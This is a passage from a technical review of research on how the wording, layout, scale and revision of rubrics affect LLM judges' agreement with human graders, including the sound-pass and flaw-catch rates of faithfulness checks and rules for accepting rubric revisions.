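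Most of the changes were small. When the list ran from top to bottom, 24% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench changed, by an average of 1.2 points. A shift of this size could decide which of two similar answers a training run rewards, but a move from 4 to 5 doesn't change whether an answer passes if the pass mark is 3.

The changes didn't always make the judge worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen-Bench rose from 0.57 to 0.58 with the descending list and to 0.59 with the random one. For Qwen3-8B, the random list lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.48. A high rate of changed scores shows that a judge is unstable, but finding out which version of the rubric is better requires a comparison with human labels.

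Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the instability arises because judges favor certain positions in the list of scores, as they might in a multiple-choice question. They gave six open models ten versions of each rubric, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, 28% to 17%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Because the judges read the same prompts but differed in which positions they favored, no single order would suit them all.

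As a control, the experiment included ten runs with the levels in the usual order. The average over ten different orders agreed better with human ratings than the average of these ten runs in 8 of 12 comparisons, and was never clearly worse. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave over a single run, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8% of it.

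Averaging over orders also changed which answer scored highest on 15–41% of prompts, compared with the fixed order. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, since averages can fall between whole numbers. Even so, a training method that rewards the top-scoring answer would have rewarded a different answer on these prompts.

Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the preference by changing the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list made the preference about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, helped most, weakening the preference by about a third.

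### The length of the scale and the tone of the rubric

A longer scale lets a judge draw finer distinctions, but it doesn't necessarily bring the judge's scores closer to human scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one set is consistently higher. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

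The paper recommends a 0–5 scale, but its results are weak evidence for a general rule. The human raters changed scales along with the model judges. On the 0–10 scale, agreement among the six human raters, all men, fell to 0.84, from about 0.90 on the other two scales, while the models agreed with one another slightly more. The dip at 0–10 may therefore have come partly from the human raters. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0–10 for chat answers, although each task had only 25 items.

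Xu and colleagues tested rubrics with two, three, five and nine levels. For five of their six judges, the preference for certain positions was weakest with three or five levels, and it was often strongest with two or nine. The result for two levels may not apply to yes/no checks, because the two-level rubric kept two of the descriptions from a longer scale of quality. A middling answer might fit neither description, which leaves more room for position to affect the judge's choice. A question such as "does the source state this claim?" has fewer in-between cases, and neither study of scale length tested that kind of question.

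A rubric's tone may also affect scores. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) rewrote the official rubric for a US history exam in two versions, one that emphasized what an essay did well and another that emphasized what it lacked. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded ten essays with each. On a scale of 0–6, the average score was 0.2 points above the human graders' average with the positive version and 1.2 points below it with the negative one. The original, neutral wording matched the human scores most often, about 74% of the time.

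A drop of 1.2 points is large, but ten essays are too few to estimate the effect reliably. The negative version may also have changed the standard. Pol and Xie used software to check that each rewording was close in meaning to the original, but a rubric that directs attention to faults can pass that check and still be stricter. For a citation check, "fail the answer if you find any weakness in its sourcing" is stricter than "pass the answer if every central claim has a supporting citation".

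### Examples, context and separate calls

A developer can also keep the criteria and change how much help the judge gets in applying them. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on two tasks, grading school essays and deciding whether an answer followed its instructions. The human scores stayed fixed while the judges' rubrics varied. For rubrics with several criteria, there were three versions:

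- **Batched:** the judge received all the criteria in one call.
- **Separate:** the judge received each criterion in its own call.
- **Edited:** the judge received each criterion in its own call, with added context and three scored examples.

Judging each criterion in a separate call had the largest effect. On instruction following, where the criteria were yes/no questions, GPT-4o's agreement with people (Kendall's tau) was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with one batched call. Llama's was 0.445 with separate calls and 0.166 with one batched call. In the batched version, the judges' answers leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suggest that a judge forms an early impression of the answer and then sticks to it. In a faithfulness rubric, incorrect "yes" verdicts would let unsupported claims pass and lower the flaw-catch rate.

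Xu and colleagues found a related problem when one prompt asked for scores on several criteria. They changed the order of the criteria, and in 58 of 60 tests a criterion's score depended on its place in the list. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset, and the largest was 0.8. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids this order effect.

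Separate calls helped less consistently on the essays. They usually gave better agreement than a batch, but GPT-4o's agreement on the content criterion was higher with the batch for two sets of essays (0.696 against 0.673, and 0.652 against 0.610). Essay criteria such as content and organization overlap, so seeing them together may sometimes help a judge tell them apart.

Comparing the edited version with the separate one shows the combined effect of the context and examples, but not the effect of each. With GPT-4o as the judge, they improved agreement on all 13 essay criteria. For example, tau for word choice in one set of essays rose from 0.452 to 0.554. With Llama, they lowered agreement on three of the five criteria for that set. They made little difference to either judge's agreement on instruction following.

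This is likely because the essay examples answered the same writing task and were graded on the same criteria, while the instruction-following examples came with different questions. The explanations attached to examples may also matter. Huynh and colleagues cut the number of examples from 10–18 to three in a rubric that asked for one overall essay grade. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on a set of essays whose examples came with explanations, and rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on a set whose examples had none.

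Splitting a judgment into criteria did not always help. On the essays, it seemed to help most where the overall rubric was complicated. On instruction following, GPT-4o's agreement with people was higher when it gave a single overall rating (0.536 without examples and 0.585 with them) than when it answered separate yes/no questions (0.464). These figures aren't directly comparable, because each one compares the judge with people who used the same kind of rubric. Huynh and colleagues also note that the yes/no version counted every question equally, although some matter more to an answer's overall quality. The same weighting problem arises when a faithfulness rubric splits an answer into claims, which is one reason to identify the central claims first.

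### Predicting verdicts without the answer

If a criterion's wording influences verdicts, it should help predict them, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that it helps a great deal. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, grade answers from four other models against HealthBench criteria. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the conversations or the answers. On criteria it had not seen, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was 80–88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

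The paper acknowledges that the result doesn't show that the wording caused the verdicts. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers to a question about chest pain will advise seeing a doctor, but few will give the correct dose of an unusual drug. A classifier that learned which criteria are hard could predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

The same applies to the words that best predicted a failure, such as "fails" and "not". They may come from HealthBench's criteria for mistakes, which a good answer should not meet. A better test would also train the classifier on human verdicts for the same answers and check whether the judge's verdicts were easier to predict than the human ones.

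Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments to try to test causes more directly. In the first, they kept the criterion fixed and had another model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. Across 493 pairs, the judge passed the answer meant to meet the criterion and failed the other in 38% of cases. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% and reversed the correct verdicts in 18%. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some answers may still not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The judge did poorly, but this result is more about a small model's ability to read answers than about the wording of rubrics.

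The second experiment kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped in 17% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32% for answers by Llama. The paper treats every unchanged verdict as an error, which is too strict. An answer that never mentions blood tests meets neither "recommends a blood test" nor "advises against a blood test", so a good judge would fail it both times. The published counts fit this explanation. The judge failed both versions in 82% of the Gemma cases and 65% of the Llama cases, but passed both in only 1% and 3%. The judge also ran at temperature 1, which makes verdicts vary more between reruns, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied.

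In a faithfulness rubric, the opposite of "Does the source support this claim?" is "Does the source fail to support this claim?", and a developer who wants to test whether a judge tends to say yes should use that form. "Does the source contradict this claim?" is not the opposite, because the source may not address the claim at all, as with Answer A's remark about accidents.

A judge that passed every answer would be useless, yet it would show no rerun noise or wording effects. Tests of wording therefore need to be paired with tests that change the answers. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu kept the rubrics of HealthBench and WildBench fixed and altered the answers by negating sentences, deleting them or adding irrelevant ones. Negating sentences lowered scores sharply. Adding irrelevant ones had much less effect, and it often took changes to more than 35% of the sentences to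 lower a score by a quarter. A similar test of a citation rubric would change a figure in a sound answer, or replace its source with an irrelevant one, and check that the verdict changes.

### Fixing the interpretation in advance

A developer can also have a model interpret the rubric once and then make the judge use that interpretation for every answer. This is the idea behind RULERS, a method that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. It has three stages:

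1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, with rules about what evidence each item needs. The program stores the checklist and reuses it unchanged.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the evidence against the rules.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 answers with human scores, converts the results to the human scale.

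The second stage scores each quality by adding up the marks and dividing by the maximum. Marks of 2, 2, 1 and 0 on four items give 5 out of 8, or 0.63, which the program then converts to the range for that quality.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS agreed with human graders of student essays much better than a prompt that simply asked for a score. Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.71 for RULERS and 0.46 for the simple prompt. Part of the gain came from the score conversion in the third stage, since applying it to the simple prompt's scores raised kappa to 0.54. The rest presumably came from the checklist and the evidence.

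The advantage nearly disappeared on summaries, which are closer to the faithfulness setting. RULERS scored 0.40, against 0.37 for the simple prompt and 0.39 for another checklist method, both with the conversion. The standard errors were about 0.03, so these differences could be due to chance. With 100 human-scored examples instead of 200, RULERS had the lowest score of the three.

Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement on all four of the paper's benchmarks, including from 0.71 to 0.68 on essays and from 0.40 to 0.37 on summaries. These drops are also within the margin of error, but their consistency suggests that evidence helps a little. A person can also check a quoted passage faster than an unexplained score. The program can confirm that a quotation comes from the text, but it still relies on the judge to decide whether the passage justifies the mark.

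Hong and colleagues also paraphrased the rubrics and reversed the order of their criteria. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady for RULERS and changed more for methods that use the rubric's text directly. However, overall agreement can stay the same while many individual scores rise and others fall. Converting scores to the human scale may also explain some of the steadiness, since another method that adjusts its scores afterwards was steadier too. A fixed checklist also does not repair a vague rubric. If the model writes a checklist that counts any citation as a "supporting citation", the judge will repeat that mistake on every answer.

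### Wording a faithfulness check

None of these experiments reworded a citation check and measured the sound-pass and flaw-catch rates before and after. The nearest evidence comes from the criteria for consistency and grounding, and from yes/no questions about instructions. On that evidence, a check for the bus-lane answers might read:

> Does the cited source state or directly entail this claim? Quote the passage you relied on, then answer yes or no.
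>
> Example of yes: the source reports a drop from 42 to 38 minutes, and the claim is "about 10% faster".
>
> Example of no: the source reports the same figures, and the claim is "25% faster".

The best-supported choice is to give each check its own call. Separate calls more than doubled agreement on yes/no questions for both judges that Huynh and colleagues tested, and they remove the effect of criterion order. However, an answer with five central claims and two checks per claim then needs ten calls instead of one.

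The evidence moderately supports pointing the judge to a specific text. For most judges, scores on criteria that do this changed least when the scale was reversed. Judges can also agree closely with people when given a reference answer. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026), gpt-5-mini was given the correct answers and graded responses to questions about medical images. It agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers, for a kappa of 0.93. A citation judge may not do as well, because finding support in a long document is harder than comparing a short answer with a key.

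Examples are worth including if they show the same check applied to similar material, with one clear pass and one clear fail. They can also lower agreement, as the results for Llama show, so a developer should test them on the judge in use. The evidence for a neutral tone comes mainly from ten essays, but using one takes no extra effort. There is modest evidence that asking for a quotation improves scores, and better evidence that it makes errors visible.

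If a rubric needs a numbered scale, three to five levels are a reasonable default. Averaging scores over three random orders of the levels is likely to help more than running one order three times, at least for judges that strongly prefer certain positions. A comparison of models should use the same version of the rubric for every answer, because a difference in the rubric's wording could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in answer quality.

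Small edits to a rubric need testing as well as large ones, using the statistical methods described later for accepting a reworded rubric. Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after they added one example of a 4-point answer to the rubric for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers changed.

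## Experiments that change what the rubric requires

Rewording a rubric changes some scores, but changing what it requires can make a judge that passed nearly every sound answer fail nearly all of them. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* by grading the same answers repeatedly while varying the checks, their layout and the judge.

### Security reports with planted flaws

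Asgari and colleagues invented 12 cloud-computing systems and wrote an inventory of each system's settings, which included two security weaknesses. In one system, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the system keeps no log of who does so. Each system came with two correct reports and four reports with one flaw each. The flawed reports missed a weakness, invented one, put one in the wrong place or exaggerated what an attacker could do. The judge saw the inventory, a report and the rubric.

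For the experiments on revising rubrics, the researchers added three reports per system and one more real weakness, which the rubric writers never saw. One of the added reports is flawed only because it leaves out that weakness. A rubric can catch this omission for the right reason only if it includes a general question about other weaknesses. The larger set has 36 sound reports and 72 flawed ones.

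The researchers knew the right verdict on every report because the flaws were planted, but invented reports may be easier to grade than real ones. They therefore repeated the main tests on two datasets with human labels. They used 146 summaries of conversations and meetings from SummEdits, half of which people had labeled as consistent with the source. They also used 160 answers from RAGTruth, which language models had written from retrieved passages or news articles. People had marked the hallucinations in these answers by hand, and half of the answers were faithful.

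The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, listed from smallest to largest. Sonnet did most of the judging, and Opus wrote and revised most of the rubrics. The rubrics were checklists of yes/no questions, and one "no" failed the whole answer unless the experiment was testing another rule.

### Requirements the task never set

The researchers compared six checks per system that a person had written with twelve that Opus had written from the inventories. Both rubrics caught every flawed report in the smaller set, but they passed very different shares of the sound ones:

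| | Hand-written checks | Checks written by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no checklist** | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| **Same checks as one paragraph** | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| **Each check scored 1–5, pass mark 4** | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| **Yes/no checklist, range over three judges** | 95.8–100% | 0–4.2% |

Changing the checks moved the sound-pass rate by about 90 points, compared with a few points for changing the layout or the judge. Across all the rubrics, the rate ranged from 2% with Opus's eight most important checks to 100% with no checks, when the judge only had to say whether the report was correct. Bagaria and colleagues had found that a rubric's text predicts verdicts, but they did not show that it causes them. Here the reports and the judge stayed the same, so the checks must have caused the difference.

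Opus's checks failed sound reports by requiring things that were not part of the task. One check required the report to recommend closing public access to the payroll folder, and others covered minor settings. The sound reports described the weaknesses accurately but failed because they gave no advice. A check that requires citations will likewise fail sound answers if the answering model was never instructed to cite sources.

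Adding checks did not always make more sound reports fail. Going from two hand-written checks to six raised the flaw-catch rate from 52% to 100%, while the sound-pass rate stayed at 95.8%. By contrast, only 21% of the sound reports passed Opus's checks, even when just the four most important were used.

With no checks, the models made the opposite error and passed most reports that had missed a weakness. Sonnet passed all of them, Haiku 83% and Opus 75%, because the prompt didn't include an instruction to look for omissions.

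The choice of judge model mattered much more when reports were graded on a general scale from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and usefulness. When a report needed a 5 on all three to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the sound reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%, so the pass rate partly reflected how readily each model gives a 5.

All three judges came from one company, so the small differences between them on the checklists may not hold for judges from other companies. The Google and OpenAI judges used for the newer FACTS document scores differ much more. A developer who finds a judge too strict has good reason to examine the checks first, but the choice of judge may matter too.

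The combination rule also had a large effect. A shorter rubric that Opus wrote for the same systems passed 5.6% of sound reports when every check had to pass and 69.4% when one "no" was allowed. But allowing one "no" can also let flawed reports pass. In the system with the exposed payroll files, the hand-written rubric caught five flawed reports, four of them through a single check, and those four would have passed under the looser rule.

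### Checks that forbid light inference

RAGTruth is the closest of the three tests to grading an answer's faithfulness to its sources. Opus wrote ten general checks and ranked them by importance. Sonnet then graded the answers with no checks, the first three, the first six or all ten:

| Rubric | Sound-pass rate | Flaw-catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| **No checks, one overall verdict** | 80.6% | 88.1% |
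| **3 checks** | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| **6 checks** | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| **10 checks** | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Going from three checks to ten raised the flaw-catch rate by 2.5 points but made the judge fail another 36% of the faithful answers. Youden's *J*, the flaw-catch rate plus the pass rate for faithful answers minus 1, fell from 0.70 to 0.36. The ten-check rubric would therefore give a much weaker training signal.

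Three checks on answers that drew on several passages caused much of the damage. The check against conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers, depending on the run. The check against merging passages into a claim the source does not make failed 15–17, and the check against filling gaps in the source with an unsupported answer failed 11–14.

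One question was why the software company Oracle had two chief executives. According to the passages, its founder, Larry Ellison, had stepped down and two people would share the job. One answer was that Oracle had two chief executives because Ellison had stepped down. The human annotators accepted it, but it failed the checks on inferences and unsupported answers. Another answer also included the claim that the arrangement was meant to provide stability, which was not in any passage, and the annotators marked it as a hallucination. Without a checklist, the judge graded both answers correctly.

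The first answer draws a small inference that the passages support, while the second invents a motive. A check that forbids every inference would fail both. It could also fail a bus-lane answer that reported a fall of "about 10%".

Layout mattered more on RAGTruth than on the security reports. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of faithful answers. Layout probably mattered more here because many of the failures were borderline. A judge giving an overall verdict can overlook a doubtful inference, but under all-must-pass, a single strict "no" fails the answer. On the security reports, the advice was clearly missing whichever layout the judge used.

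On SummEdits, the change was smaller. Going from no checks to ten lowered the share of sound summaries that passed from 91.1% to 76.7% and raised the share of flawed summaries caught from 76.0% to 83.6%. General checks rarely required anything that a consistent summary lacked.

### Multiplying small errors

Under all-must-pass, small errors multiply across checks just as they do across citations. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of sound answers and the errors are independent, the share of sound answers that pass all ten is

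0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

A developer who reviewed the ten checks one at a time would find that each passed about 95% of sound answers, but together they would fail 40%. For 90% of sound answers to pass all ten, each check could wrongly fail only about 1%.

On the security reports, multiplying the pass rates of the separate checks within each system predicted the actual sound-pass rate to within 2 points. This method is less accurate when checks overlap. If errors on the three strictest RAGTruth checks were independent, only about 19% of the faithful answers to questions would pass those three, but 34% passed all ten. One inference can fail several checks at once, as one in the Oracle answer did, so the failures fall on fewer answers than they would if errors were independent.

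Even without human labels, a developer can look for checks that require something the task doesn't. A check that fails nearly every answer in a varied sample may be one of them. Reading a few of the failed answers will usually show whether the requirement is unreasonable or the flaw is that common.

### How accuracy hides a strict rubric

People who test judges often plant errors in good answers, so most of the answers in their test sets are flawed. Accuracy then depends mainly on the flaw-catch rate:

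accuracy = (share of flawed answers × flaw-catch rate) + (share of sound answers × sound-pass rate)

Opus's shorter rubric for the security reports caught 98.6% of flawed reports and passed 5.6% of sound ones. On a test set that is 90% flawed, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.986 + 0.1 × 0.056 = 89%. The hand-written rubric caught 83.3% and passed 97.2%, which gives 85%. The worse rubric therefore appears to be better. On a balanced set, its accuracy would be 52%, about the same as guessing, against 90% for the hand-written one. The published rates imply that the worse rubric has the higher accuracy whenever more than about 86% of the reports are flawed. (The paper puts this point at 80%.)

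Other summary scores can hide the same problem. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents' work, many with planted faults. One small judge flagged every faultless record and 99% of the faulty ones, but had an F1 score of 0.852. F1 combines the share of faulty records that the judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and gives no credit for passing faultless records. About three quarters of the records were faulty, so most of the judge's flags were correct.

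The GPT-4o judge that passed almost every FACTS answer benefited from the reverse imbalance. Reporting the sound-pass and flaw-catch rates separately exposes both problems.

### Rubrics written by models

Opus's strict checks raise the question of whether language models can write good rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. The same judge used either a rubric written by a model or one written by human experts who saw only the user's request. Its choices were more accurate with the human rubrics, with a gap of 27%.

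Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. In many, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary answers. But such answers are common in faithfulness grading, where the judge must not be swayed by a confident tone. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed requirements that a person would infer, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors.

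Opus made the opposite mistake on the security reports by adding requirements nobody intended. In both cases, the model had to guess an unstated standard, and a more capable judge would not have corrected the guess.

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) examined whether different models apply a model-written rubric in the same way. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73–0.81, depending on the criterion, with a rubric that Llama had written for chat replies, but between −0.04 and 0.16 with one it had written for summaries of biomedical papers.

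On biomedical summaries, the judges' scores correlated weakly with human scores even when the rubrics were written by humans (0.30 or less), so the low agreement doesn't show that model authorship was the problem. The task may have been too hard for the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and are now old. Still, the results suggest that a developer shouldn't assume a rubric that works for chat will also work for factual material.

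### Learning a standard from labels and losing it again

Asgari and colleagues then showed that a small set of labels could correct the rubrics Opus had written. They gave Opus 36 security reports from four of the 12 systems, each with a pass-or-fail label, the judge's verdict and the judge's answer to each check. The labels came from how the researchers had built the reports, although in the prompt they attributed them to security analysts. They used 46 human labels for SummEdits and 48 for RAGTruth.

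The labels came without explanations, so Opus had to infer the standard from the disagreements. On the security reports, it treated advice as optional, removed the checks for it, and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. On RAGTruth, it rewrote all ten checks to target serious hallucinations and to allow paraphrase, light inference and minor errors in side details.

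The researchers next asked Opus to review the corrected rubrics without labels. The prompt told it to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread and flaws that no check would catch. The table gives the sound-pass rate followed by the flaw-catch rate:

| | Written by Opus | Corrected from labels | After self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security reports** | 6% / 99% | 83% / 100% | 78–81% / 85–88% |
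| **SummEdits** | 73% / 80% | 78% / 82% | 59% / 86% |
| **RAGTruth** | 43% / 91% | 71% / 89% | 48% / 95% |

The SummEdits and RAGTruth figures come from answers that Opus had not seen while correcting the rubric. The security figures include the 36 reports Opus had learned from. On the other eight systems, the corrected rubric passed 75% of sound reports.

On RAGTruth, the first round of self-review reversed most of the correction. Opus replaced the check that allowed slips in side details with one that required every name, number and date to be exact. The revised rubric failed 14 faithful answers that had previously passed, and passed none that had previously failed. On SummEdits, Opus wrote that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit", but those clauses were there because of the human labels.

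The corrected security rubrics became too lenient instead. All three models made it harder for the rubric to catch anything its writer had not foreseen. For nearly every system, Opus deleted the open question about other weaknesses, calling it "vague" in one note. The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a list of the weaknesses it expected. Haiku wrote the expected answer into the check for several systems.

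Self-review also made the hand-written rubric reject more sound reports. It had passed 97% of them before revision. After four rounds, Opus's revisions passed 6% in one run and 11% in another, while Haiku's passed 6% and Sonnet's 64%. The revisions mostly added demands for security advice, the same requirement that had made Opus's original rubric so strict. Keeping the number of checks fixed made the drop smaller but did not prevent it.

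Restricting Opus to deleting or merging checks worked best. The security rubrics' sound-pass and flaw-catch rates changed by at most about 3 points, and the RAGTruth rubric barely changed. On SummEdits, however, merging produced longer checks, and the sound-pass rate fell from 78% to 71%.

Asgari and colleagues also had the model write its own test reports, each with an intended verdict, and revise the rubric wherever the judge's verdict differed. The judge gave the intended verdict on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real reports that were sound. The model had included security advice in the test reports it meant to pass, so the tests shared the rubric's mistake.

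The prompts for self-review did not say that advice was optional or that light inference was acceptable. Stating these rules might reduce drift, but the experiment didn't test that. Stating a standard also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it, since the prompt for the first RAGTruth checklist said that a claim counts as supported if the source "directly implies" it, and Opus still wrote checks under which reasonable inferences failed.

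When asked for a verdict without a checklist, Sonnet passed 81% of faithful RAGTruth answers and caught 88% of flawed ones, a balance at least as good as the corrected rubric's. The comparison is rough, because the figures without a checklist come from all 160 answers and those for the corrected rubric come from 112. But a developer should still compare a detailed checklist with a plain request for a verdict before adopting the checklist.

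Revising a rubric without human labels can help if the revision uses evidence from outside the model doing the revising. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares how often answers from a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion. The method adds criteria to cover gaps and removes those that the weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than the stronger model's, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation between scores from these rubrics and scores from expert rubrics rose from 0.36 for the first drafts to 0.43 after two rounds of revision.

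This doesn't contradict the results on self-review, because Tkachenko and colleagues measured how well the rubrics rank answers. Their scores add up weighted criteria, so a criterion that every answer fails lowers all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Under an all-must-pass rule, the same criterion would fail every answer. Their evidence also has a weakness, because if stronger models tend to offer unrequested advice, a criterion that requires it will appear to identify better answers.

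### Credit and blame for each check

When a rubric fails too many sound answers, its developer needs to know which checks cause the failures. Counting how often each check fails an answer is misleading, because several checks may fail the same answer. Asgari and colleagues instead assign each check a share of the failures using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it.

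If we add the checks to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict under all-must-pass changes from pass to fail at the first failing check. If the answer fails *n* checks, each of them is the first failing check in 1/*n* of the possible orders, so each receives a share of 1/*n*. Checks that the answer passes receive nothing.

If the answer is flawed, the share counts as credit for a catch. If the answer is sound, it counts as blame. The paper works through an example with four checks and five answers:

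| Answer | Correct verdict | Checks that failed it | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | Fail | 1 | 1 credit |
| **R2** | Fail | 1 and 2 | ½ credit |
| **R3** | Fail | 2, 3 and 4 | ⅓ credit |
| **R4** | Pass | 4 | 1 blame |
| **R5** | Pass | None | None |

Check 1 gets 1 + ½ = 1.5 credits, check 2 gets ½ + ⅓ = 0.83, and checks 3 and 4 get 0.33 each. Check 4 also gets 1 unit of blame. The credits total 3, the number of flawed answers that failed the rubric, and the blame totals 1, the number of sound answers that failed it.

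Check 1 should stay because R1 would pass without it. The paper calls this a unique catch. Check 4 should go because R4 would then pass, and checks 2 and 3 would still catch R3. Removing only check 2 or only check 3 would change no verdicts, but removing checks 2, 3 and 4 together would let R3 pass as well. The developer needs to recalculate the shares after each change.

Blame can mislead in a similar way. After Opus had revised the hand-written rubric for the payroll system, the same three checks failed all three sound reports. Each check received one unit of blame, but removing only one of them would not have let any report pass, because the other two would still have failed every report. A developer can use blame to choose which checks to examine, but then has to test the effect of removing them together.

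The method needs only one label per answer and the judge's existing verdicts, but it assumes that the judge would answer a check the same way if the other checks changed. On the security reports, 2.1–3.5% of answers changed when the same checks appeared in a longer or shorter list, close to the rerun noise of 0–3.2%. Batching and order affected other judges much more, so a developer should test this assumption.

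Asgari and colleagues used these shares to examine the 186 security checks that models had deleted during self-review. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two shared any blame for failing a sound report. The models had mostly deleted checks that caught flaws and kept or added the ones that failed sound reports.

### Four rules for accepting a revision

The researchers then tested whether a program could use labels to block harmful revisions. They compared four rules:

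- **A regression test** accepts a whole revision only if it does almost no damage on the labeled answers. The number of sound answers passed and the number of flawed answers caught may each fall by at most one, and no unforeseen omission may slip through.
- **A freeze** prevents any change to checks that came from a person or from labels. It also blocks new checks that fail more than half of all answers.
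- **A credit rule** blocks the deletion of any check with a unique catch and the addition of any check with blame. It also blocks rewrites that fail another sound answer or lose a unique catch.
- **A combined rule** applies the credit rule and the freeze together.

Each rule decided using one set of labels, and the researchers scored the result on other answers. This table shows the effect of two rounds of free revision on the rubrics that Opus had corrected from human labels, again with the sound-pass rate first:

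| Rule | RAGTruth | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|
| **Before revision** | 71% / 89% | 78% / 82% |
| **Accept everything** | 48% / 95% | 59% / 86% |
| **Regression test** | 71% / 89% | 59% / 86% |
| **Freeze** | 54% / 95% | 63% / 86% |
| **Credit rule** | 59% / 84% | 65% / 86% |
| **Combined rule** | 71% / 91% | 69% / 86% |

The regression test worked on RAGTruth because the harm from the revisions was visible in the labeled answers. On SummEdits, the second round of revision passed the test because it lost only one consistent summary in the labeled set. The test also failed on one series of revisions to the security rubrics. A revision by Sonnet changed no verdicts on the four labeled systems but lowered the sound-pass rate on the other eight from 96% to 71%.

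The freeze preserved the open question about other security weaknesses, but it allowed harmful new checks that failed fewer than half of the reports. The sound-pass rate fell to 83% on one series of Haiku's revisions.

The credit rule kept most of the overly strict checks out of the hand-written security rubric. But it allowed the models to delete the open question, and the revised rubrics caught only 25–50% of unforeseen omissions. Each system had only one such omission. To keep the test fair, the researchers hid a report's own label when deciding which checks would grade it, which left no label to show that the question was useful. A check for a rare flaw can look worthless because the labeled set contains no other example of that flaw.

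The combined rule was the most reliable on the security reports. It still caught every unforeseen omission that had been caught before, and 92–96% of sound reports still passed under the hand-written rubric. It failed seriously only once, when Sonnet rewrote the open question so heavily that the program treated it as a new check. The rewritten check failed one sound report in each system, and the share of sound reports that passed fell from 75% to 58%.

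Freezing checks also blocks improvements. In a separate series of RAGTruth revisions that kept the number of checks fixed, the credit rule alone finished at 86% and 93%, better than the rubric it started from. The combined rule stayed at 71% and 89% because it had frozen all ten corrected checks. The combined rule had nothing to freeze when the starting rubric had not been corrected from labels. On RAGTruth, the sound-pass rate of that uncorrected rubric fell from 43% to 36%, as it did when every revision was accepted. The regression test prevented this fall.

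These results support using the combined rule for routine edits and a regression test on fresh labels as a final check, as Asgari and colleagues recommend. There is too little evidence to settle smaller differences between the rules. The RAGTruth test had 56 answers of each kind, so a gap of 5 points is about three answers. The decisions held up when Haiku or Opus replaced Sonnet as the judge, but every judge, rubric writer and reviser was a Claude model. Other companies' models might drift towards a different standard.

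### When judges agree with each other but not with people

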